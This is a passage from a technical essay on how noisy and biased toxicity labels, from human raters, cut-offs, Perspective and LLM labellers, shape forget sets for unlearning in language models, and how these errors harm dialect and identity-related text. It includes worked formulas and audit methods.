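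ToxiGen's posts are machine-written and deliberately about minorities, so they probably exaggerate how often people disagree. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* used 25,500 real news comments, each with five ratings from African American raters, five from LGBTQ raters and five from a control group that was neither. On average, LGBTQ raters were slightly more likely than the control group to call a comment toxic, and African American raters did not differ reliably from the control group.

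Disagreements in opposite directions cancel out in these averages. The African American and control groups' mean ratings differed by at least one point on a four-point scale for about 12% of comments, and the same was true for the LGBTQ and control groups. In both comparisons, 71% of these comments mentioned an identity, compared with about half of the comments on which the groups' means were equal.

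Raters' votes also depend on what they see when labelling. Yue and Vance report on 9,903 Civil Comments replies that other researchers had asked new raters to label, this time showing them the comment being answered. These raters called 1.2% of the replies toxic, compared with 7.2% for the original raters, so at most a sixth of the original toxic labels survived. Context can also make text look more toxic. In Suvarna and colleagues' data, it changed some labels from harmless to toxic for posts about Muslims, Black people and women.

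### Cut-offs

A developer can try to avoid contested comments by moving the cut-off. Ilharco and colleagues used only comments scored above 0.8. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) removed comments with 10% to 50% toxic votes and used the rest to detoxify GPT-2. With four raters, the rules give the following results, assuming Xu and colleagues also removed comments at exactly 50%.

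| Rule | No toxic votes | One | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least half | harmless | harmless | toxic | toxic | toxic |
| Above 0.8 | not used | not used | not used | not used | toxic |
| Drop 10% to 50% | harmless | dropped | dropped | toxic | toxic |

The share of raters who must call a comment toxic for it to pass the same cut-off depends on how many raters it had. A score above 0.8 requires every rater if there are four or five, but only nine if there are ten.

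Both rules keep many doubtful comments out of the forget set, but dropping comments also keeps them out of the retain set. Judging from Yue and Vance's data, about a quarter of the comments that count as harmless have at least one vote for toxicity or for a subtype such as insult. Identity words are more common in contested comments, so a developer who drops contested comments probably loses many of the harmless sentences about minority groups that are needed in the retain set.

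A high cut-off can make the remaining errors more uneven between groups. Suppose 30% of raters misread a typical harmless comment in AAE and 10% misread one in standard English. Under the half rule, 348 of every 1,000 harmless AAE comments end up in the forget set, compared with 52 of every 1,000 in standard English, a ratio of about 7. If all four raters have to agree, the numbers fall to 8 and 0.1, but the ratio rises to 81. The 30% and 10% are invented, but the pattern follows from the formula whenever raters misread one group's comments more often than another's.

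A high cut-off also selects comments that raters agree on, but raters can all make the same mistake. If 80% of raters misread a comment, as the control raters did with the one about gay family members, four out of four will call it toxic 41% of the time. Xu and colleagues found that removing contested comments has limits. After detoxification, their models still got disproportionately worse at predicting harmless tweets in AAE and harmless tweets with identity words.

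A high classifier score doesn't mean that raters agreed. The naively trained classifier on Jigsaw's slides gave even a film festival announcement a toxicity score above 0.8. Hartmann and colleagues found that researchers often choose cut-offs such as 0.7 ad hoc and don't report them.

Developers who filter training text sometimes use much lower cut-offs, because they would rather lose harmless text than keep abuse. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) uses Perspective scores of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. A filter set at 0.05 would have dropped even "I saw him yesterday", which Perspective once scored at 0.06. Researchers may use another cut-off to grade the finished model. Xie and colleagues count a continuation as toxic above 0.5 and severely toxic above 0.8.

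### The same text under a new labeller

Gehman and colleagues scored RealToxicityPrompts with Perspective in 2020. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored the same prompts in February 2023 for *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023). About 10,000 prompts had changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 had changed from non-toxic to toxic. They report a 49% fall in the number of toxic prompts, but the counts they list fall from 21,744 to 11,676, which is 46%.

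The change was larger at the top of the scale. Gehman and colleagues had picked 25,000 full sentences with scores of 0.75 or more, and only 5,228 still scored that high. A developer applying the same 0.75 cut-off to the same sentences would have got a forget set about a fifth as large. Pozzobon and colleagues did not compare the two versions with human judgments, so the fall could reflect fewer false positives, more missed abuse or both.

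Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored the outputs of 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark, and 24 of them changed rank on the main toxicity measure. One OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd. If researchers score new outputs but keep the old scores for the prompts, models look less toxic than if both were scored together, because many of the "toxic" prompts no longer count as toxic.

Hartmann and colleagues note that Perspective processed only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit that Jigsaw's documentation didn't mention. Abuse at the end of a long comment could therefore end up in the retain set.

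Many developers will now use a language model as the labeller. Yue and Vance asked Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 the question that the Civil Comments raters had answered. Haiku called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". The table shows how often each labeller flagged comments that the raters had judged non-toxic, grouped by how many second-person words, such as "you" and "your", the comments contained.

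| Labeller | No second-person words | Four or more |
|---|---|---|
| One human rater | 6% | 10% |
| Detoxify | 3% | 8% |
| Claude Haiku | 12% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet | 17% | 52% |

The human figure comes from comparing one randomly chosen rater per comment with the majority of the others. Detoxify's cut-off is set so that it flags as many comments as the crowd. The Claude models flag far more, but high flag rates don't fully explain the link between second-person words and false positives. When Yue and Vance had seven language-model labellers flag only as many comments as the crowd did, each still flagged harmless comments with four or more second-person words at least three times as often as those with none.

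Haiku may flag comments that say "you" more often because they are ruder. To test this, Yue and Vance replaced "you" with "they" in replies that fewer than 20% of raters had called toxic, and Haiku's flag rate fell from 28.4% to 19.5%. Among comments that no rater called toxic, Haiku also flagged those with "you" more often. Some of those flags are defensible. One comment in this group reads "Clearly, you ate lead paint chips as a child", which is arguably less rude when it isn't aimed at the reader.

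Language models also treat groups differently. *Rating the Raters* (2026) estimates how hateful a comment has to be before a model labels it hateful, and compares this threshold with what human ratings would predict. For comments aimed at gay people, the models generally had a higher threshold. For comments aimed at Black people, more capable models generally had higher thresholds and less capable ones lower thresholds. Switching to a more capable labeller could therefore leave more anti-Black abuse in the retain set, even if the new model is better at most other things.

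### Why overall agreement hides these errors

Researchers usually validate a labeller by checking how well it agrees with people on a random sample. The common measure is Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of comments on which labeller and people agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how many comments each flags. Kappa depends only on how many errors there are of each kind. It carries no information about which comments they fall on.

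Suppose 80 of 1,000 comments are toxic, and 200 of the 920 harmless ones contain "you". Two labellers each find 60 of the toxic comments and wrongly flag 46 harmless ones, so both have a kappa of 0.61 against the true labels. One flags 5% of harmless comments, whether or not they contain "you". The other makes all 46 errors on comments with "you", so it flags 23% of the harmless comments that contain the word and none of the rest. The same arithmetic applies if the 200 comments are in AAE or mention gay people.

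A random sample may contain none of the comments that matter. The word "queer" occurred in 0.06% of the Wikipedia comments that Dixon and colleagues counted, so a random sample of 1,000 would include, on average, fewer than one comment with the word.

In Yue and Vance's data, the hidden errors reversed a finding. Replies deeper in a thread contain "you" more often. By the crowd's labels, toxicity falls by 0.12 percentage points with each level of reply, but by Haiku's labels it rises by 0.93. Yue and Vance prove that even a labeller with a kappa of 0.9 that flags as many comments as the crowd could produce any result from a fall of 1.30 points to a rise of 1.65.

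Two attempts to improve Haiku's prompt made the false rise larger. One added eight labelled examples, which raised its kappa from 0.25 to 0.27, and the other stated that addressing someone is not toxic in itself. Agreement is still worth measuring, because labellers with a higher kappa distorted this trend less on six of the seven collections that Yue and Vance tested. But it can't replace comparing error rates on particular kinds of comment.

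Applying Yue and Vance's results to forget sets is an inference, because they did not unlearn anything. In a 5% sample of their data, 7.5% of comments were toxic by the crowd's votes. Haiku flagged 65.0% of those and 18.8% of the rest. For every 1,000 comments, a forget set built from Haiku's labels would therefore contain about 49 that the crowd called toxic and 174 that it did not. Nearly four in five comments in the set would be non-toxic by the crowd's standard, and many of those would be ordinary replies to another person. Unlearning them could make a model worse at giving advice, disagreeing with someone, or producing counter-speech, which often addresses the abuser directly.

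How far this applies depends on the text and the question. In conversations between people and chatbots, Haiku did not flag turns with "you" more often than others. For comments from Reddit, Gab and Wikipedia talk pages, Yue and Vance asked it a narrower question suited to each collection, such as whether a comment was hate speech or a personal attack. Haiku then flagged harmless comments with "you" 3 to 8 percentage points more often than those without, compared with 17 points on the news comments. A developer who wants to remove hate speech should therefore ask the labeller about hate speech, and test it on the kind of text the forget set will contain.

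### Testing the choice

If the labels come from votes, the developer should count the comments that one changed vote would have kept out of the forget set. It also helps to build the set at two or three cut-offs and compare the share of each version that is in AAE or mentions an identity. If that share rises with the cut-off, either the strictest version contains proportionally more real abuse against those groups or the raters misunderstand the comments in the same way. People who know the groups' usage have to read the comments to find out which.

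A developer who uses an automatic labeller should run a second one, trained on separate data, on the same sample and compare their false-positive rates for each kind of comment. The developer should save the scores with the date, model version, cut-off and any prompt, since the provider may change the model.

Human checks should deliberately include more of the rare kinds of comment. This need not bias the overall estimate, as long as the developer knows each comment's chance of selection. Yue and Vance use a method that, applied to the number of truly toxic comments in a set, gives

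$$\hat{T} = \sum_{i} p_i + \sum_{i \in S} \frac{Z_i - p_i}{\pi_i}.$$

Here $p_i$ is a model's predicted probability that comment $i$ is toxic, $S$ is the sample of comments that people label, $Z_i$ is their label (1 for toxic, 0 for harmless) and $\pi_i$ is the comment's chance of being in the sample. The second sum corrects the model's errors on average, however bad its predictions are. With about 1,000 human labels allocated this way, Yue and Vance could rule out the rise in toxicity that Haiku's labels had produced.

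## Finding out what the set marked for removal contains

An estimate of how many comments in a forget set are truly toxic does not describe the rest. Unlearning the rest does little harm if most of them are remarks about printers, but if most are people talking about being gay, the model may get worse at that subject. To find out, people have to read some of the comments and sort them.

Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) found in *What to Forget in Unlearning?* that the choice of forget set can matter a great deal. They wanted models to stop reciting 50 chosen songs and books, and built one forget set with a standard keyword search for text resembling those works. Averaged over six models, the number of passages the models could recite fell by 21% for the chosen works and by 23% for works they were supposed to retain. These percentages don't carry over to toxicity, because lyrics are very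 different from insults, but a search for toxic text also brings in text that merely resembles it.

### Five kinds of flagged text

Most comments that a labeller flags as toxic are of one of these kinds:

- Attacks on people, which insult, threaten or demean a person or a group. One of the toxic templates that Dixon and colleagues used reads "⟨term⟩ people are gross and universally terrible".
- Profanity without a target, such as "the damn printer is broken again".
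- In-group speech, which includes ordinary AAE ("I saw his ass yesterday") and reclaimed slurs among members of the group.
- Talk about identity, such as "I am a gay man".
- Counter-speech, such as "stop calling Muslims terrorists".

Some comments fit none of these, like the reading recommendation that Claude Haiku called toxic, so the readers also need a category for other harmless text. They need a rule for mixed comments too, and a simple one is to count any comment containing an attack as an attack, even if it also discusses identity.

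Only the attacks clearly belong in the forget set. Whether untargeted profanity belongs there depends on the product, since a tutor for children and an assistant for novelists need different vocabularies. In-group speech, talk about identity and counter-speech belong in the retain set. Dividing the attacks further may be worthwhile. Mohanty and colleagues note that harassment, threats and discrimination differ in severity, and that treating a forget set as uniform may be too coarse for content moderation.

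### Estimating the shares from a sample

The developer draws $n$ comments at random from the forget set, and readers sort them without seeing the original label or score. If $k$ of the $n$ comments are of a given kind, the estimated share and its approximate 95% interval are

$$\hat{q} = \frac{k}{n}, \qquad \hat{q} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{q}(1-\hat{q})}{n}}.$$

Here is an invented result for 400 comments from a forget set of 50,000:

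| Kind | Comments read | Share | Margin (points) | Estimated number in the forget set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on people | 208 | 52% | ±4.9 | 26,000 |
| Profanity without a target | 88 | 22% | ±4.1 | 11,000 |
| Talk about identity | 40 | 10% | ±2.9 | 5,000 |
| In-group speech | 28 | 7% | ±2.5 | 3,500 |
| Other harmless text | 24 | 6% | ±2.3 | 3,000 |
| Counter-speech | 12 | 3% | ±1.7 | 1,500 |

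The size of the forget set barely affects the margin of error, so reading 400 comments gives about the same margin for a set of five million as for one of 50,000. Halving the margin requires reading four times as many comments.

The formula fails for very rare kinds of comment. If the readers find no counter-speech, it gives a margin of zero, which is wrong. The upper limit in that case is about $3/n$, or 0.75% for a sample of 400 comments, so a forget set of 50,000 could still contain up to 375 comments that oppose abuse.

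These margins cover only sampling error. Readers who don't know AAE will make the same mistakes as the original annotators, and reading more comments won't help. If readers recognise 70% of in-group speech, never mistake anything else for it, and find a share of 7%, the true share is 10%. People who know the usage should therefore reread a random part of the sample, including comments that the other readers called attacks. All readers should see the message that a comment replies to, because context can change the label.

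### A worked example with two dialects

One overall share can hide a large difference between groups. In an invented example, a developer has 100,000 comments, 5% of them in a minority dialect. In both groups, 8% of comments are truly toxic, and the classifier catches 80% of those. It also flags 5% of the majority's harmless comments and 10% of the minority's.

| | Majority | Minority dialect |
|---|---|---|
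| All comments | 95,000 | 5,000 |
| Truly toxic | 7,600 | 400 |
| Toxic and flagged | 6,080 | 320 |
| Harmless | 87,400 | 4,600 |
| Harmless but flagged | 4,370 | 460 |
| All flagged | 10,450 | 780 |
| Harmless share of flagged comments | 42% | 59% |

A false-positive rate of 5% sounds low, yet more than two in five of the majority's flagged comments are harmless. There are so many more harmless comments than toxic ones that a small percentage of them adds up. For a group with toxicity rate $t$, catch rate $c$ and false-positive rate $f$, the harmless share of the flagged comments is

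$$\frac{f(1-t)}{f(1-t) + c\,t}.$$

The harmless share of the majority forget set therefore depends on how common toxic text is in the developer's source. With the same classifier, the share would be 6% in a collection that is half toxic and 86% on a site where 1% of comments are toxic.

The example assumes that both groups' comments are toxic at the same rate. This assumption affects the comparison, but the harmless shares would be equal only if 14.8% of the minority's comments were toxic, nearly twice the majority's rate.

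In this example, an audit of the whole forget set would find that 43% of it is harmless, close to the majority's figure. A random sample of 400 comments would contain about 28 in the minority dialect, too few for a useful estimate (the margin would be 18 points). The developer should instead sample each group separately, for instance 200 comments from each, which gives margins of about 7 points. The overall share is then

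$$\hat{q} = \sum_h W_h\,\hat{q}_h,$$

where $\hat{q}_h$ is the share found in group $h$ and $W_h$ is that group's share of the forget set, here 0.93 and 0.07.

Toxic comments that the classifier missed end up in the retain set, so reading the forget set won't reveal them. In the example, 1,600 such comments make up 1.8% of the retain set's text. Reading a sample from the retain set would show that it contains toxic comments, and whether it has enough harmless talk about each group.

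### What a classifier learns from the two sets

Some unlearning methods train a new classifier to tell the forget set from the retain set. Let $p_1(x)$ be the probability of text $x$ in the forget set and $p_2(x)$ its probability in the retain set, and let $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ be the shares of all texts in each. The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct set. If a share $\eta$ of texts like $x$ are in the forget set and the classifier gives them the probability $D$, its average loss on them is

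$$-\eta \log D - (1-\eta)\log(1-D),$$

which is smallest when $D = \eta$. An ideal classifier thus outputs the true share, and by Bayes' rule its log-odds are

$$\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta} = \log\frac{p_1(x)}{p_2(x)} + \log\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_2}.$$

The last term is the same for every text, so the classifier ranks texts by how much more common they are in the forget set than in the retain set. This ratio does not measure harm. Other things being equal, a word that is more common in text labelled toxic raises a comment's score, whatever the reason for the difference.

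The Wikipedia counts by Dixon and colleagues are enough to work out how much "gay" adds. With the same inputs as before (3% of toxic comments, 0.5% of all comments and a toxic share of 9.6%), the word's frequency in non-toxic comments is

$$\frac{0.005 - 0.096 \times 0.03}{0.904} \approx 0.0023,$$

and its contribution is

$$\log\frac{0.03}{0.0023} \approx 2.5.$$

This multiplies the odds that a comment is toxic by about 13. The published counts are rounded, so the true contribution could be from about 2 to a little over 3.

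By the same calculation, "queer" adds 2.2, "homosexual" 1.8 and "black" 0.2, while "heterosexual" subtracts 0.4. If a classifier treats each word separately, the odds for "I am a gay man" are about 20 times those for "I am a heterosexual man". (The count for "heterosexual" is very small, so this ratio is rough.)

A classifier that reads whole sentences can do better. The ratio for a text of $N$ words splits exactly into one term per word,

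$$\log\frac{p_1(x)}{p_2(x)} = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{p_1(w_i \mid w_{<i})}{p_2(w_i \mid w_{<i})},$$

and each term depends on the words before it. After "I am a", the word "gay" may be no commoner in toxic comments than in others, and then it should add nothing. But the classifier can learn this only if the retain set contains enough such sentences with correct labels. A developer who drops contested comments, or whose raters mislabel them, removes the evidence that would correct the score.

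### Distributional unlearning

*Distributional Unlearning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Koyejo, 2025) defines the goal of unlearning in terms of the same two distributions. The developer edits the training data so that its distribution $p$ is far from the forget distribution $p_1$ and close to the retain distribution $p_2$. Distance is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$, the average of $\log q(x)/p(x)$ over texts drawn from $q$. It is zero if the distributions are identical, and it grows as $p$ gets worse at predicting text from $q$. The edited data must satisfy $\mathrm{KL}(p_1 \,\|\, p) \geq \alpha$ and $\mathrm{KL}(p_2 \,\|\, p) \leq \varepsilon$ for chosen thresholds $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon$. A large $\alpha$ means strong forgetting, and a small $\varepsilon$ means little damage to the rest.

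If the developer deletes the whole forget set, $p$ equals $p_2$. The damage is then zero and the forgetting is $K = \mathrm{KL}(p_1 \,\|\, p_2)$. Any further forgetting harms the retained text. For normal distributions with equal variance, the least possible damage is

$$\varepsilon = \left(\sqrt{\alpha} - \sqrt{K}\right)^2 \quad \text{for } \alpha \ge K.$$

With $K = 2$, forgetting of 2 is free, and forgetting of 4 costs at least 0.34.

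Mislabelled comments reduce how much a developer can forget without moving the data away from ordinary text. Suppose that, as in the two-dialect example, 43% of the forget set is harmless text that looks just like the retain set. The divergence between the two sets is then at most 57% of what it would be with correct labels, so a $K$ of 2 falls to 1.14 or less. A developer who still aims for 2 has to push the data away from ordinary text, and therefore also from the harmless comments that the labeller flagged.

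Allouah and colleagues also asked how many texts a developer has to delete. In one experiment, the forget set was all Jigsaw comments containing any of five common swear words, which made up 8.6% of the training data. Such a set mixes attacks with every other use of the words, including friendly ones. They deleted part of it, retrained a simple toxicity classifier on the remaining data and measured the share of profane comments it still caught. This share stayed near 88% until they had deleted about 80% of the forget set. It then fell by nearly 20 points when they deleted the most distinctive comments first. When they deleted comments at random, they had to delete 95% of the set to reach about the same level. *Distributional Machine Unlearning via Selective Data Removal* (2026), the revised version of the paper, concludes that a small subset of a domain's texts often carries most of its statistical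 influence.

### Ranking by the ratio

Mohanty and colleagues' ranking method, published in September 2026, applies this idea to language models. It scores each Jigsaw comment by the log-odds from their small network. They train five versions of the network, each on four-fifths of the data, so that every comment is scored by a version that wasn't trained on it. The developer then deletes the highest-scoring comments in the forget set, up to the budget.

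Mohanty and colleagues prove that the true ratio gives the best possible ranking for a fixed number of deletions. With that number fixed, the choice of texts affects the divergence from $p_1$ only through the average of $-\log(1-\eta)$ over the deleted texts, where $\eta$ is again the share of texts like the deleted one that are in the forget set. This quantity rises with the ratio, so deleting the texts with the highest ratio achieves the most forgetting. It also does the least damage to the retain distribution. But $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the distributions of *labelled* text, so wrong labels can still lead to the wrong texts being deleted.

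A mislabelled comment's score depends on how often the labeller makes the same mistake. If the labeller marks a share $\eta$ of similar comments as toxic, the comment's score is $\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$ minus the constant. With the overall toxic share again at 9.6%, a harmless comment of a kind that the labeller marks as toxic 2% of the time scores −1.6. The score is 1.4 at 30% and 5.2 at 95%. In one run, the forget-set comments scored 4.6 on average, ranging from −10.9 to 22.7.

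An isolated mistake therefore does little harm, because the comment goes to the bottom of the ranking and stays in the training data unless the developer deletes nearly everything. The lowest-ranked comments that Mohanty and colleagues list include a polite message about following guidelines and an apology for calling someone a rude name. A consistent mistake is more dangerous, because if raters nearly always call a certain usage in AAE toxic, the method will delete harmless examples of it before many real insults. The word "gay" falls between these two cases. Its contribution of 2.5 is well below the average score, so the word alone would not put a comment among the first deleted.

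This answer comes from the formula, since Mohanty and colleagues did not break down their ranking by dialect or identity. Their network separates the two sets with an AUC of 0.97 (1 is perfect) on comments not used in training, but this score measures agreement with the labels, so a network that had learned the raters' mistakes would score equally well.

A low score also doesn't mean a comment is harmless. The ten highest-ranked comments on the list are all obscene abuse, but the lowest-ranked one reads "Thank you, and the same to you. Worm." The third-lowest is a long message about magazine covers that ends in an obscene insult. It may rank low because the method cuts off each text after 128 tokens. A small budget would thus remove overt obscenities but leave politely worded insults in place.

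The ranking is still useful for an audit, because readers can look for isolated labelling mistakes at the bottom and consistent ones near the top. Comments chosen this way have to stay out of the random sample used to estimate shares, because they are not typical of the forget set.

### What filters removed from real corpora

The largest published example of removal by word list is C4, a collection of English web pages that Google used to train its T5 models. Its makers dropped every page that contained any word from a public list of "dirty, naughty, obscene" and otherwise bad words. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the corpus with and without this step. The list removed 30 million of 395 million pages, which was 8% of the pages but 21% of the text. The dropped pages were on average more than three times as long as the others, as expected, since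 a long page has more chances to contain a listed word.

The losses differed greatly by dialect:

| Variety of English | Pages removed by the word list |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| Other English | 7.2% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |

Dodge and colleagues also found that the list disproportionately removed text about LGBTQ+ identities. A word list involves no annotators and no trained classifier, so neither can explain these gaps. But the sevenfold difference probably overstates the effect on AAE speakers, because the dialect estimates depend on the words in a page, and swear words can distort the comparison as they do for tweets. These percentages also don't show how much of the removed text was harmless.

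Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) report much smaller effects in *What Are They Filtering Out?*. They took five samples of English web pages from 2024, each with about 103,000 pages, and used Wikidata, a public database, to identify the gender and origin of people named in them. Their "post-colonial" category includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. They applied seven filters and counted how many mentions of people each one removed. One filter used the same word list as C4 but removed single sentences instead of whole pages.

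| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective, cut-off 0.8 | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| fastText classifier trained on Jigsaw data | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check, cut-off 0.8 | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
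| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Similarity to OpenWebText | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

The C4 list removed mentions of Western women almost twice as often as mentions of Western men. Much of the removed text is probably pornography. The list's five most frequent matches were "dick", "sex", "porn", "ass" and "nude", and the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the filters removed was pornographic actor. Stranisci and Hardmeier say that such removals are not necessarily bad. The Hatebase matches look more like mistakes, because they include "slave", "blacks" and "married to", which would match a lot of history and biography.

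The Perspective result is evidence against the idea that every toxicity filter strips minorities out of a corpus. Perspective removed about one mention in 900, at nearly the same rate for all four groups. It removed only about six mentions of post-colonial women per sample, so the estimate for them is imprecise, but a difference like the one Dodge and colleagues found for dialect would have been obvious. The C4 list removed a smaller share of mentions of post-colonial people than of Western people of the same gender. The two filters based on similarity to "good" text, which don't look for toxicity, removed far more than any toxicity filter. They also removed a larger share of mentions of men than of women, and let through most of the sentences that the toxicity filters had flagged.

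A developer who filters web text with a strict Perspective cut-off can therefore expect to lose very little text about well-known people from any of these groups. The result doesn't extend to all text by and about minorities. People with a Wikidata entry appear mostly in news and reference writing, where AAE and reclaimed slurs are rare, and the result doesn't cover sentences like "I am a gay man", which name no one. It also depends on the cut-off and on the version of Perspective, which gave far fewer high scores by 2023 than in 2020.

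The low removal rate is also less reassuring for unlearning than for filtering. A filter that drops 0.1% of a corpus leaves the model 99.9% to learn from, even if every dropped sentence was harmless. An unlearning method trains on the flagged sentences themselves, so the risk depends on what share of them is harmless. That share can be high even when the classifier flags very few sentences, and Stranisci and Hardmeier do not report it.

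The set's contents also depend on the classifier. Perspective flagged 459 sentences, profanity-check 2,155 and the fastText classifier 2,649. Profanity-check flagged 90% of the sentences Perspective flagged, but only 36% of those fastText flagged. If one developer used fastText and another used profanity-check on the same pages, their forget sets would largely differ, and a sample from one would not show what the other contains.

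## How each unlearning method passes on the labels' mistakes

The damage from harmless comments in the forget set depends on the unlearning method. Some methods train the model on the forget set, which mostly affects text that resembles the mislabelled comments. Others use the labels to find a direction inside the model that represents toxicity and then weaken it, which can also affect text unlike anything in the forget set.

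### Gradient ascent

The loss $L(\theta; x)$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to text $x$, so it is high when the model predicts the text badly. Its gradient $g_x$ lists how fast the loss changes with each weight. Ordinary training moves the weights a small step against the gradient. Gradient ascent moves them along the average gradient of the forget set $F$:

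$$\theta' = \theta + \eta\, g_F, \qquad g_F = \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{f \in F} g_f,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If the step is small, a first-order approximation gives the new loss on any text, whether or not it is in the forget set:

$$L(\theta'; x) \approx L(\theta; x) + g_x \cdot (\theta' - \theta) = L(\theta; x) + \eta\, g_x \cdot g_F.$$

The change is the learning rate times the dot product of the two gradients. The dot product is positive when training on $x$ and training on the forget set would move the weights in similar directions. *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) derives the same rule for training steps on retained text.

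A mislabelled comment raises its own loss, because its gradient's dot product with itself is always positive. To see what happens to other harmless text, suppose that a share $h$ of the forget set is harmless and the rest is attacks, with average gradients $g_H$ and $g_A$. Then

$$\Delta L(x) \approx \eta\left[(1-h)\, g_x \cdot g_A + h\, g_x \cdot g_H\right].$$

The term with $g_A$ remains even if every label is correct, because harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" share words with insults aimed at gay men. In an invented example, a harmless AAE sentence has a dot product of 0.3 with the attacks and 0.6 with the mislabelled comments, which make up 7% of the set. The label errors then cause 13% of the damage. If the dot product with the attacks is only 0.05, they cause 47%. The formula implies that correcting labels helps most with harmless text that looks little like abuse, so harmless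 text that shares its vocabulary with abuse needs some other protection.

The gradient is larger for words the model predicts less well. For a word that the model predicts with probability $p$, the gradient with respect to the model's raw score for that word has size $1-p$, which is 0.1 for a word predicted at 90% and 0.99 for a word predicted at 1%. If a model predicts AAE less well than standard English, a mislabelled comment in AAE will therefore tend to change the weights more than one of the same length in standard English. *Confess What You Know* (2026) describes a related problem, in which text that a model has already partly forgotten still produces large gradients and causes avoidable damage elsewhere.

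Gradient ascent also has no natural stopping point, because the gradient grows as the text becomes less likely. Ilharco and colleagues tried it on GPT-2 Large as a baseline for their own method. The share of toxic outputs fell to zero, but perplexity on Wikipedia articles rose above ten billion. The average toxicity score of the outputs rose from 0.06 to 0.45, presumably because Detoxify gave middling scores to gibberish.

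Lu, Isonuma and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Transfer Unlearning*, limited the damage by applying gradient ascent to single words. They took hateful sentences about women and had GPT-4 pick the toxic or biased word in each. In "Women have no backbones" it picked "backbones", but in "It was dead the moment you let the women vote, simple" it picked "women". The model they trained, GPT-2, predicts each word only from the words before it, so the training made "women" less likely after "It was dead the moment you let the", which contains no hate.

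After 50 steps with eight sentences each, perplexity on Wikipedia articles had risen only from 29.9 to 30.7. In one test, the model's preference for stereotyped sentences fell from 58.4% to 56.1% for gender, where 50% means no preference. It also fell for race (57.8% to 55.0%) and religion (67.6% to 63.8%), although all the training sentences were about women. Lu and colleagues suggest that the model represents "women" and "Black" similarly because the two words occur in similar contexts. They count the drops for race and religion as a benefit. If their explanation is right, the model may also have become less likely to write either word in harmless sentences, which their tests don't measure.

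### Why encyclopedia prose doesn't protect dialect

Most methods also train the model normally on a retain set $R$. If that part has weight $\alpha$, the change in loss becomes

$$\Delta L(x) \approx \eta\left(g_x \cdot g_F - \alpha\, g_x \cdot g_R\right).$$

The retain set thus protects a text only to the extent that it resembles that text. It usually consists of Wikipedia articles, which have little in common with harmless AAE in wording, grammar or tone. A forget set of informal comments is more similar to harmless AAE. Harmless AAE therefore probably gets little protection, though none of these papers measured the dot products for dialect.

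Training on a retain set that closely resembles the forget set also lowers the loss on the forget set, which undoes part of the unlearning. According to *How Hard Can It Be?*, the dot product between the two sets determines how much general performance a developer has to give up for a given amount of forgetting.

Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, prove a related result for linear regression. They apply gradient ascent to one deleted example $x_f$ and compare the outcome with a model retrained without it. For a large training set, the expected extra error on a retained example $x_q$ is approximately

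$$c\,\sigma^2\,(x_q \cdot x_f)^2,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the data and $c$ doesn't depend on $x_q$. They also analyse a method that gives the forget set random labels while training on the whole retain set. In the limit, its predictions match those of the retrained model on the retained examples themselves, but not on new examples that overlap with the forget set. By analogy, a model could keep its performance on the AAE sentences in a retain set and still get worse at others.

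Dolgova and Stich ran their experiments on image classifiers. After they removed the digit 9 from a model that recognises handwritten digits, the model lost the most accuracy on the digits whose internal representations were closest to that of 9. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) reports the same pattern in language models. The closer a retained sample was to the forget set in the model's representations, the more the model's output for it changed after unlearning. The paper's method therefore gives these nearby samples more weight during training.

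Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* that two common unlearning methods still worked when the forget texts were incomplete, rewritten or watermarked, as long as the core meaning survived. This doesn't show that the methods tolerate false positives, which are intact texts that don't belong in the forget set. Wang and colleagues conclude that unlearning follows meaning more than wording. If so, unlearning comments about being gay that were mislabelled as toxic could make a model worse at handling the subject, however people phrase it.

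### Task vectors

Ilharco and colleagues avoid the runaway behaviour of gradient ascent by training the model to be more toxic and then reversing the change. If fine-tuning on the toxic comments turns the original weights $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ into $\theta_{\text{ft}}$, the task vector $\tau$ and the final weights are

$$\tau = \theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{pre}}, \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{pre}} - \lambda\tau.$$

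They choose $\lambda$ on separate validation data. If the fine-tuning consists of plain gradient steps, $\tau$ is $-\eta$ times the sum of the forget set's gradients along the way. The first-order change in loss on a text $x$ is then

$$\Delta L(x) \approx \lambda\,\eta \sum_t g_x \cdot g_F(\theta_t),$$

so mislabelled comments do harm by the same route as in gradient ascent. The difference is that the gradients come from a model that is getting better at predicting the comments, so they tend to shrink during training.

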